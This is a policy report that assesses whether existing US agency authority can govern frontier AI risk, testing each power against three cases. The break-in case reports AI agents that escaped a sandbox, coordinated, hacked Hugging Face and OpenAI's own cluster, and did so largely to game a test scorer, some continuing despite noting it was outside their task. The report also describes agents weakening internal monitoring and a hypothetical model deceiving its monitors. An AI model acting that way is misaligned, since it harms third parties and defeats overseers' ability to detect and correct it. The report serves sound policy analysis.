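# Whether existing US agency authority can govern frontier and catastrophic AI risk

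## What an agency's authority consists of and which AI risks are at issue

The United States has no federal statute written for the most capable AI models. Federal agencies instead enforce older laws on consumer fraud, dangerous products, weapons, exports, national emergencies and critical infrastructure. Officials of both parties have said that these laws contain no exemption for artificial intelligence. How far the laws can govern AI risk depends on what each one allows an agency to do, to whom and when, and on which risks are at issue.

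A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. If it orders a company to do something that its statute does not authorise, the company can sue and a court can set the order aside. A president can tell agencies how to use their powers, but a presidential order cannot create authority over private companies that neither a statute nor the Constitution provides. A danger can therefore be serious and well known without any agency having the authority to address it.

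### The four parts of a power

Every power of this kind has a coverage, a trigger, a standard and a remedy. The coverage is the persons, products or transactions the statute applies to. The trigger is the event that must occur before the agency may use the power, such as a sale, an export or an injury. The standard is the test of lawful conduct that the agency then applies. The remedy is what the agency can do when someone fails that test: demand information, impose a fine, order a change or halt the activity.

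Car recalls are a familiar example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, oversees them under a 1966 statute. The statute covers motor vehicles and their equipment, which includes tyres, child seats and jacks according to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*. The trigger is evidence of a defect, which can come from the agency's own testing or from owners' complaints. The agency doesn't need a fixed number of complaints or a crash before it can act.

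NHTSA has jurisdiction over defects that a group of vehicles of the same design may share and that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, such as an accelerator that sticks. It has no jurisdiction over body rust or a dead radio, even when the owner's complaint is valid.

During an investigation, the agency obtains the manufacturer's data on complaints, crashes, injuries and warranty claims. Under the U.S. Code, the government must then hear the manufacturer's case that there is no defect, or none that affects safety. If that case fails, the government must order the company to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the defect through repair, replacement or refund. The company can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof.

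Most recalls never get that far. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must tell both the government and the owners. Manufacturers start most recalls, and their own tests and inspections often find the fault before the agency hears of it. NHTSA (2025) counted 1,073 safety recalls in 2024, affecting over 35 million vehicles and other equipment. A regulator could hardly manage that volume by investigation alone, but the drawback of self-reporting is that the system depends on the company's knowledge and honesty.

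Powers also differ in timing. Before-the-fact powers let an agency set conditions before harm occurs, while after-the-fact powers let it investigate and punish afterward. The federal standards for brakes, lights and air bags are before-the-fact. A recall falls between the two, since the cars are already on the road but may not have hurt anyone. When the possible harm is mass death, the timing of an agency's powers matters much more than the size of the fine it can impose.

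Suppose the sticking accelerator is in a prototype that never leaves the manufacturer's test track. There is no owner, purchaser or dealer to notify, and the federal standards apply to vehicles that companies make or import for sale. The recall power is therefore almost no use, even though the defect is the same and the test driver is in just as much danger. Much of an AI developer's work similarly takes place inside the company, on models it has not released.

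### From training to use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained with a very large amount of computing power. The company that trains it is the developer. A business that uses someone else's model in its own product or operations is a deployer.

The developer first trains the model by having computers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that are scored automatically, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Many of these tasks require the model to work as an agent, running code and using software tools over many steps. The developer tries to confine this activity to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The developer also runs evaluations to test what the model can do, including hacking. The model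 therefore acts on real machines while it is still in training, and a flaw in the sandbox can let it act on computers that belong to other people.

Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, including some that help develop the next model. The developer may then release the model by selling access through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall downloaded copies. Deployers then build the model into systems such as a bank's customer service or a hospital's records.

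Not every model goes through all of these stages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of a serious security failure that summer, reports that in May and June 2026 the ChatGPT developer began reinforcement learning on several research models it did not intend to release. It also shows that models inside the company can run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI had withheld some protections from its hacking evaluations to learn what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less prone to break into infrastructure during such a test.

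A model can therefore be most dangerous before release, when outsiders have the least contact with it. A statute triggered by a sale, a shipment or an injured customer may not apply at that stage, because none of those need have happened yet.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of one event causing mass casualties or very large losses. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The way such an event happens matters legally.

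In a case of misuse, a person sets out to do harm and uses a model to help. Criminal law can deal with that person if the police find them in time, but this leaves open what the developer should have tested, withheld or blocked beforehand.

In an accident, the system fails or does something its developer did not foresee, without a culprit of that sort, and the developer notices and corrects the fault. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot promptly detect, stop or reverse. The difference depends on how quickly and reliably the developer can respond, so an accident can become loss of control unnoticed. Loss of control need not be catastrophic, since a short episode with little damage qualifies if the developer could not catch it in time.

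This border matters to regulators because recall-type safety law relies on companies to find and report their own faults. A company that has lost control of a system may not know there is anything to report.

### The three test cases

This report tests each federal power against three cases. Each section on a power ends with a short verdict on those cases, based on whether an agency could have learned of the danger and made the developer act on it before people were harmed.

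**The pathogen case.** A developer releases a model to the public, and a novice with no laboratory training uses it to get material help toward a biological weapon. The model gives him guidance and corrects his mistakes in ways a textbook or search engine could not. The developer did not intend this and may have tried to prevent it. This misuse happens after release and involves a paying customer, or at least a user, so it is closer to ordinary commerce than the other cases are. The difficulty is that an agency that can act only once people fall ill acts too late to prevent the harm.

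**The break-in case.** In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Most agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to communicate and got out of the sandbox. By OpenAI's account, an internal research model was the main driver, and no human directed the attack.

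On 12 May, during a training run, an agent used a software store on OpenAI's internal network to leave a note for other agents, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the same store in early July did not recognize its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

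On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had extended their access to several groups of machines. Between 13 and 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own involvement on 21 July.

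OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as set. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's investigators leaned towards a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for the solutions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, those investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions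 between 9 and 13 July. Under either explanation, the agents were cheating on a test. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their assignment but carried on, and a few declined to join.

The damage was modest, far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they had reached was five datasets with apparent links to hacking tests. The incident does meet the definition of loss of control, because the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July and the alert at OpenAI that led to the discovery came eight days later, on 19 July. OpenAI was slightly more guarded, calling the incident a "warning shot" that showed loss of control to be possible. The models' reasoning was not monitored during these tests, and OpenAI estimated in hindsight that its current system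 for doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the loss of control. The company credits its own alert of 19 July, which it connected to Hugging Face a day later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed under state law on 16 November 2026, alleges that by OpenAI's own claim it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public material. No court has tested these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied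 that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI at its invitation, which an agency with the power to demand records would not need. Their inquiry focused on 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's network. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although the researchers reported that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected some of their judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their substantive claims.

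In the internal-model case, a developer uses an unreleased model for AI research, including work on its successor. Staff see signs that the model is evading their oversight. For example, it might behave differently when a monitor is running, or switch a monitor off and give a false account of what it did. The developer has sold nothing, and nobody outside the company has been harmed or knows what is happening.

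This case is hypothetical, but parts of it have a precedent. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, and that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The public knows about this because the company announced it. The break-in case also had a victim, Hugging Face, which had its own logs and reasons to speak, and which went public five days before OpenAI did. The internal-model case has no such victim. Unless a law requires the developer to report what its staff have seen, or gives an agency a reason to ask, the government has no way to learn of the danger in time to act on it.

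## The argument that existing law has no exemption for AI

The best-known version of the claim comes from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, under President Biden. On 25 April 2023, the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission pledged to enforce their existing laws against automated systems. Khan said in the FTC's announcement that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Khan (2023), in *Regarding the Joint Interagency Statement on AI*, added that each of the four agencies already had the legal authority to combat harm from AI.

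The harms discussed were familiar. Khan spoke of fraud and discrimination, and the announcement concerned civil rights, competition, consumer protection and equal opportunity. The following week she wrote in the New York Times that AI tools were novel but not exempt from existing rules. Her examples, according to Reuters' *U.S. FTC to enforce law to curb risks of artificial intelligence*, again included fraud, as well as the power of dominant firms.

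Khan's critics replied that Congress had never put the FTC in charge of AI. In July 2023, a demand for information the agency had sent OpenAI leaked to the press. A letter to Khan on the Senate Commerce Committee's website objected that the agency was policing AI without explicit authority from Congress. It also argued that computer code, apart from its use by a consumer, cannot violate the FTC's statute. Khan and her critics could both be right about the text, since a law that never mentions AI can still have no exemption for it.

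Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made FTC chairman in January 2025, has relied on existing law with more restraint. He told House appropriators in 2025 that the agency would see how things went and address problems as they arose, according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*. He argued that AI was changing so fast that it would be something else by the time regulators understood it. Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript* that Ferguson told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the FTC must not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator".

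By September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar disclosures from other developers, the FTC had opened a broad investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Trump and people close to his administration were by then pointing to the FTC and the Justice Department as agencies that could enforce existing law in the absence of new regulations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Trump wrote that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to". Khan had used the claim that existing law has no AI exemption to warn companies that AI would not shield them, whereas Trump and his allies were using it to explain why the country could manage without new rules.

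### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that existing law has no AI exemption may mean that a law applies to conduct involving AI, that an agency can enforce a law against the company that built the model, or that enforcement can prevent a catastrophe. For example, a novice who develops a biological weapon commits a federal crime whether he uses a chatbot or library books. But an agency can act against the model's developer only if a statute covers what the developer did, such as releasing the model with weak safeguards. Even with such a statute, a case that begins after people fall ill cannot prevent those illnesses.

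The gap is hard to see in Khan's examples because an agency can often correct fraud and discrimination afterwards, by ordering the company to stop and sometimes by getting people their money back. An agency has no comparable remedy after an epidemic.

### Testing the premises

Opponents of new legislation argue that Congress does not need to pass a new law because existing statutes are neutral about technology and so cover the harms that AI causes. They also argue that enforcement after one harm deters companies from causing others.

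The soundest of these premises is that the law is neutral about technology. The FTC Act of 1914 prohibits unfair or deceptive practices without listing them. Congress left the terms undefined on purpose so that the agency could develop them case by case, as Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said at the April 2026 hearing. The four agencies took the same approach in 2023. *Joint Statement on Automated Systems* (2023), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, quotes their resolve to protect people's rights regardless of how they are violated.

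The FTC has already used its 1914 law in this way against companies with poor data security. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that most of these cases ended in settlements. The companies agreed to adopt specified security practices and submit to outside audits, and in several cases they had to delete models built with illegally collected data.

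The lack of an exemption for AI doesn't mean that existing statutes cover the harms at issue here. The road-safety statute has no exemption for aircraft, but NHTSA cannot recall an aircraft because the statute covers motor vehicles. Similarly, a statute with no AI exemption may still apply only where there is a consumer, a sale or an export. A developer that keeps a model internal has not sold it. To use its consumer protection power, the FTC would have to argue that the company's handling of its own research model was likely to injure consumers who had never come across it. LawAI cites commentators who call that power an "awkward tool" for national-security dangers such as weapons development, which the agency has not traditionally dealt with.

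Courts have also become less willing to let agencies read old statutes broadly. For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the words mean, though they must still respect discretion that Congress has given an agency. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) when it barred the Environmental Protection Agency from using a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. A licensing scheme for frontier models that rested on the word "unfair" would invite the same objection. A lawsuit against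 one developer over one incident would be safer because it claims much less power, but the judge would still owe no deference to the FTC's reading of the statute. Cruz cited both decisions as reasons for Congress to define and limit the agency's powers more carefully. New legislation would not end the litigation either, since *Governing AI R&D* (2025) predicts challenges to AI rules under the First and Fourteenth Amendments as well as administrative law.

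The premise about deterrence is partly right. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has reason to build a better sandbox and watch what its agents are doing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring would have given it earlier warning, which suggests it could have taken more precautions. But deterrence works best when harms are frequent, visible and small enough for the company to pay for, and catastrophes are none of these.

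Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and that the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The total expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk entirely would prevent five times its cost in expected damage, yet a developer that counted only its own losses would not buy it. Raising the penalty above $50 billion would make no difference, because the developer could not pay the excess. The $500 million figure also assumes that the government always finds out who was responsible. If it did so only half the time, the developer's expected loss would fall to $250 million.

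The FTC has weaker remedies against companies than the argument implies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had used to obtain most consumer refunds in fraud cases did not authorise it to obtain money for consumers. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepts that the decision was correct and says that Congress could fix the problem by legislation. The agency can still obtain money under other provisions in some cases. But at the April hearing Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, complained of a settlement in which the agency ordered the dating services Match and OkCupid not to deceive people in future, without requiring restitution or penalties.

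Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products, but he has also compared AI to an ordinary tool. He said in September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison fits the pathogen case fairly well, but in the break-in case, by OpenAI's account, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A fine can make a developer more careful about systems it knows it can't fully control, but it can't make the developer respond to behaviour it hasn't noticed.

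### The case for relying on existing law

Agencies can use their existing powers now. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defence, to require reports from developers of powerful models. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department had begun requiring them by 29 January 2024, about three months later. Congress could easily have taken that long to arrange hearings on a bill. The FTC took its first steps towards the 2026 investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported.

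Agencies also know how to use their own statutes. The FTC has investigators, decades of precedent and lawyers who have negotiated many settlements, whereas a new regulator would have to hire people who understand frontier models and compete for them with the companies it oversees. Two advocacy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, spent months searching existing statutes for unused powers over AI. They concluded in Tech Policy Press' *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* that the government could do a lot about significant risks even if Congress did not act. Supporters of new legislation can accept that conclusion, because agencies can use their existing powers while Congress debates new ones.

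Ferguson's warning about acting too early is harder to answer. A rule written for today's models may regulate the wrong thing in two years, and companies will keep spending money to comply with it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), though leading advocates of regulation, warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that premature government action could lock in outdated requirements, hold back safety research and strengthen the largest companies. They add that a regulator without enough expertise may come to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Case-by-case enforcement avoids some of these problems because the agency acts on events that have already happened, and a mistaken legal theory fails in one lawsuit.

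Executive action is fast, but a later president can undo it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Neither the public nor a developer deciding whether to spend heavily on security over several years can rely on a requirement that the next president may revoke.

### The case for new legislation

The main objection to relying on existing law for catastrophic risk is about timing. The FTC sues over deceptive claims after the fact, whereas a drug company must prove its product safe and effective before selling it. When the potential harm is small, waiting for it does little damage, and the regulator learns something. But when the harm could be mass death, the government may discover the violation only when the catastrophe happens.

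Existing law includes some powers that apply in advance, such as export licensing. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Enforcement after a violation can also set conditions on future conduct. LawAI suggests that FTC settlements with developers could require safety practices and audits, and that a series of such cases would come to resemble licensing. But each settlement binds only the company that signed it, and the FTC would first need a violation that a court was likely to recognise. LawAI regards this approach as a possible stopgap, not a permanent substitute for formal licensing.

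Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier models call for earlier intervention. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or after release, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways around them. Third, models can spread beyond the developer's control. After Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms, and a court order against Meta could not have retrieved those copies.

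The proposal begins with safety standards and with reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing. It also considers giving an authority the power to penalise violations and, for the most dangerous activities, requiring a licence to deploy a model or even to develop one. It cites two precedents for regulating development. An experimental aircraft needs special certification before its test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess their security risks and accept inspections, whether or not they sell anything. A comparable rule for AI would cover a model that its developer uses only internally, which a rule about sales would not.

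The paper has two weaknesses as evidence. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which might benefit if licensing kept smaller rivals out. Its account of dangerous capabilities was also largely a forecast and, according to the paper, models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have them. Its warning that a model could have serious effects before wide release has held up well, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

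LawAI reached a similar conclusion in a legal memorandum on whether the government could, without a new statute, track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. Its short answer is "no", and it says that robust oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation". This answer is more persuasive because LawAI deliberately included far-fetched powers in its survey. However, LawAI was testing existing law against a comprehensive licensing regime. Someone who thinks that reporting duties and occasional intervention would be enough could accept its analysis and still see less need for Congress to act.

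A difficulty for even that more modest position is that, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The group says this is also true of the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. An agency may be able to punish a developer for lying about its safeguards, but that power wouldn't cover a developer that honestly describes poor ones. For the same reason, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the development of frontier models largely unregulated and asked for dedicated guardrails in addition to sector-specific rules.

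Congress could create such a duty without writing today's technical standards into law. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill under discussion in 2026, for leaving those standards out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would avoid the problem by regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of particular models or uses, much as American law already regulates financial firms and insurers. A duty on the company could cover its research before it had a product to sell.

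## Attempts to list the powers agencies already hold over AI

According to *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, nobody had yet comprehensively surveyed the federal government's existing powers to put guardrails on AI across the economy. Both sides of the argument over whether existing authority is enough assume that someone knows what those powers are.

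A government can lose track of its powers over AI because old statutes don't mention AI, and a lawyer can't find the relevant ones by searching for the term. For example, one provision of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, during a national emergency, close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. LawAI notes that these could arguably include most of the computers and data centres used for AI, although no president has ever used the provision and a court might disagree. Few people know enough about both radio law and data centres to notice the connection.

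Some powers have also been delegated. Congress gave the president the power to demand information under the Defense Production Act, for example, and a presidential order passed it to the Commerce Department. Agencies can also get used to reading their own statutes narrowly, and few have staff who understand the technology. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry. An agency may also leave a power off its list because it might otherwise have to explain why it has never used it.

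### The 2019 order and its template

The first formal attempt at a list began on 11 February 2019 with President Trump's Executive Order 13859. The order was mainly meant to promote American AI through research, data and training. It also required agencies with regulatory powers to review any powers relevant to AI and send a plan to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations. OMB had to issue guidance first, and did so about 16 months late.

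Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies until 17 May 2021 to submit their plans and publish them online. Russell Vought was OMB's director, and his memorandum is better known by its number, M-21-06. Its template had five parts:

1. statutes that direct or authorise the agency to regulate AI
2. information the agency already collects about AI in the private sector
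3. AI applications within the agency's powers
4. existing rules and processes that hold back AI
5. regulations the agency is planning or considering

The first part covered only statutes that let the agency issue regulations "specifically" on the development and use of AI applications. An agency with a broad power over dangerous products could omit that power and still answer correctly. The template had a column for the statute's name and another for a brief description.

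Vought was also more worried about too much regulation than too little. He told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". He focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specialised tasks, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. An appendix did warn that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people intended, which is how a loss of control could begin. But Vought thought existing approaches to risk were still relevant, and the template had no question about which agency could deal with such a system.

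### What the agencies answered

Lawrence, Cui and Ho, all at Stanford, looked for the plans in October and November 2022, about a year and a half after the deadline. Neither the order nor the memorandum named the agencies that had to write one, so they first had to work that out. They asked a member of the government committee responsible for deciding this but got no answer. They settled on 41 agencies, made up of the cabinet-level departments and agencies, the independent regulators and the Agency for International Development (USAID). For each, they checked the web address that agencies were supposed to use, searched the agency's site and the wider web, and looked in the government's AI library.

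They found five of the 41 plans, or 12 percent, from USAID, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Veterans Affairs. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reported the same result as an 88 percent failure rate.

The count of 41 agencies is an estimate, and some of them may not have had to answer. An agency could also have sent OMB a plan without publishing it, although that would have broken the instructions. But even if only half of the 41 had to answer, about three quarters of that half would still have published nothing. The agencies that published nothing included the departments of Transportation, Homeland Security and Commerce, all of which clearly regulate private companies. Commerce's omission matters most here because it administers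 export controls and collects information under the Defense Production Act.

The Energy Department published a plan with "None" in every section, although it enforces the secrecy of nuclear weapon designs under the Atomic Energy Act. LawAI includes that Act among the statutes that might apply to a frontier model. "None" may still have been a correct answer, since the Act was not written specifically for AI.

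The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave by far the fullest answer. Lawrence and colleagues counted 11 statutes that directly or indirectly authorised it to regulate AI applications, more than 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses of AI, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The department seems to have read the question broadly. Its *OMB M-21-06 (Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications)* describes the first part as statutes that "directly authorize" the regulation of AI in the private sector, without the word "specifically". HHS had been preparing an AI strategy, and its Food and Drug Administration had a plan for regulating AI-based medical devices. Lawrence and colleagues think this earlier work probably explains the detail. Agencies without such work would have had to start almost from scratch.

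A later report from the Center for American Progress says that HHS appeared to be the only agency to respond in detail. Elsewhere the report says that only HHS complied, which is too harsh on the other four agencies.

The deadline for answering Vought's memorandum fell four months after President Biden took office. Biden's 2023 executive order gave agencies new AI tasks, and in 2024 the Center for American Progress was still urging the agencies that had not answered the memorandum to do so.

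Agencies have since become much better at reporting on their own use of AI. Congress made an inventory of those uses a legal requirement in the defence authorisation act for 2023, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directs most agencies to update theirs every year. The Brookings Institution (2026) found more than 3,600 reported uses in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023. Agencies also had to publish plans for managing their own AI, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 19 of 24 major agencies did so on time. However, the inventories don't show whether an agency has the power to order a developer to fix an AI system.

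Lawrence and colleagues blame unclear instructions and a lack of capacity for the poor response to the 2019 order. They recommend that future orders name the agencies that must respond, define which AI applications count, and explain how to interpret a missing response. They also call for more money for technical experts and more attention from senior officials.

### Two outside inventories

Outside groups have done more of this work than most agencies. The health department's answer inspired the 2024 report by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact. The two groups examined statutes, consulted experts and had stakeholders review the results. To limit the report's length, they covered only a sample of agencies: the White House and its offices, the departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, including the Treasury and the Federal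 Reserve.

Each chapter describes an agency's existing powers, the AI risks within its jurisdiction and how it could use each power against them. The report makes more than 80 recommendations, mostly meant to protect consumers, workers and families. Its examples include the use of AI in lending decisions and tenant screening, where the risks come mainly from deployers rather than developers. The report has no chapter on the FTC or the Commerce Department, two of the agencies with the most relevant powers over frontier developers, which the two groups said were already making progress.

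LawAI's memorandum, also from 2024, is much more directly about frontier risk. LawAI divided the licensing regime it was testing into three parts, covering hardware, the creation of models and their release. It then looked for existing powers that could contribute to any part and sorted them into eleven groups, ranked by both how much the powers could do and how likely the government is to use them.

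| Rank | Group of powers | Parts of oversight it might cover | LawAI's view of likely use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Hardware, creation, release | Already in use to track creation; further use reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export controls | Hardware, creation, release | Already in use for hardware; new uses likely soon |
| 3 | Emergency powers | Hardware, creation, release | Economic powers already in use; 1934 communications power unlikely |
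| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Hardware, creation, release | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | FTC consumer protection | Creation, release | Unlikely for licensing; somewhat likely for tracking |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Hardware, creation | Unlikely to be used directly, but could help |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Creation, release | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| 8 | Copyright law | Creation, release | Unlikely to be used directly; indirect effects likely |
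| 9 | Antitrust law | Hardware, creation | Unlikely to be used directly, but could support private agreements |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Creation, release | Unlikely |
| 11 | Controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins | Creation, release | Unlikely |

The first three groups have broad wording, and the government was already using each for some AI-related purpose. Funding conditions come next because a president can probably add safety terms to federal contracts with little legal difficulty, but a developer can avoid those terms by refusing federal money. The FTC would have to proceed one company at a time.

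Powers lower on the list are less connected to safety. Copyright law could halt large training runs if developers lost the lawsuits over their training data, but those cases have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Antitrust law would help mainly if the government chose not to enforce it, so that competing developers could agree on safety standards or a joint pause.

The laws on biological weapons and dangerous pathogens rank last, although they are the closest in subject to the pathogen case. The weapons statutes punish people who knowingly help make a weapon, and LawAI found no precedent for using them to block a general technology that someone else might misuse. HHS and the Agriculture Department administer the pathogen controls, and LawAI expects that courts would reject an AI licensing system based on those controls alone.

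Part of the ranking is out of date, because the Defense Production Act was used for AI because of Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. LawAI's expectation about export controls has held up better, since the Trump administration used them against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### What the lists leave out

A list of statutes can show that an agency has a power relevant to AI without showing when the agency can use it. If NHTSA had filled in Vought's template, it could have named the 1966 vehicle safety statute and added that the statute covers software in cars. Readers of that entry would not learn that the recall power is almost useless for a prototype on a test track. Export controls and the FTC's consumer protection power could likewise appear together on a list, although a company needs an export licence before it ships anything, while the FTC must show that a practice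 has injured consumers or is likely to.

LawAI's memorandum is better on this point because it separates hardware, creation and release. But none of the three clearly covers the internal deployment of a finished model, the stage at issue in the internal-model case.

Neither inventory estimates how likely a power is to survive a court challenge. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact did not analyse the litigation risk of their recommendations, and they say someone must do so before agencies act on them. They wrote before *Loper Bright*, though they expected the Supreme Court to limit or end judicial deference to agencies. LawAI gives no odds because, it says, too much would depend on how an agency used the power. That is a fair reason, but without such estimates the length of a list is a poor measure of how much authority the government has.

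The lists also include little about staff. The Commerce Department has long used its power to demand information for surveys of industries important to defence, but according to LawAI it had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994. LawAI also doubts that HHS has the resources or expertise to oversee frontier models in general, though it might manage specialised models for drug discovery or gene editing. More recently, FedScoop reported that agencies' 2025 plans for their own use of AI again listed a shortage of people with AI skills and limited resources among the main obstacles. Judging whether another organisation's frontier model is dangerous is harder than running an office chatbot, so the shortage probably affects oversight at least as much as it affects agencies' own use of AI.

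One of the powers listed in LawAI's memorandum comes from the Defense Production Act, which lets agency heads hire experts outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. The Act also allows agencies to keep a reserve of outside executives for defence emergencies, but no such reserve was active when LawAI wrote the memorandum.

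## Whether the FTC's unfairness power reaches unlikely but catastrophic harms

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. For decades the FTC largely decided for itself what counted as unfair, but in 1994 Congress added a definition, now 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), that any unfairness case against an AI developer would have to satisfy. The definition works well for ordinary consumer harms, such as unauthorised charges on a phone bill, but is much harder to apply to an unlikely disaster that would kill thousands of people.

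### The elements of section 45(n)

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it proves all of the following, which PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45* also sets out in plain language:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to cause it.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision, so it could not win a case just by showing that the United States has a policy against biological weapons.

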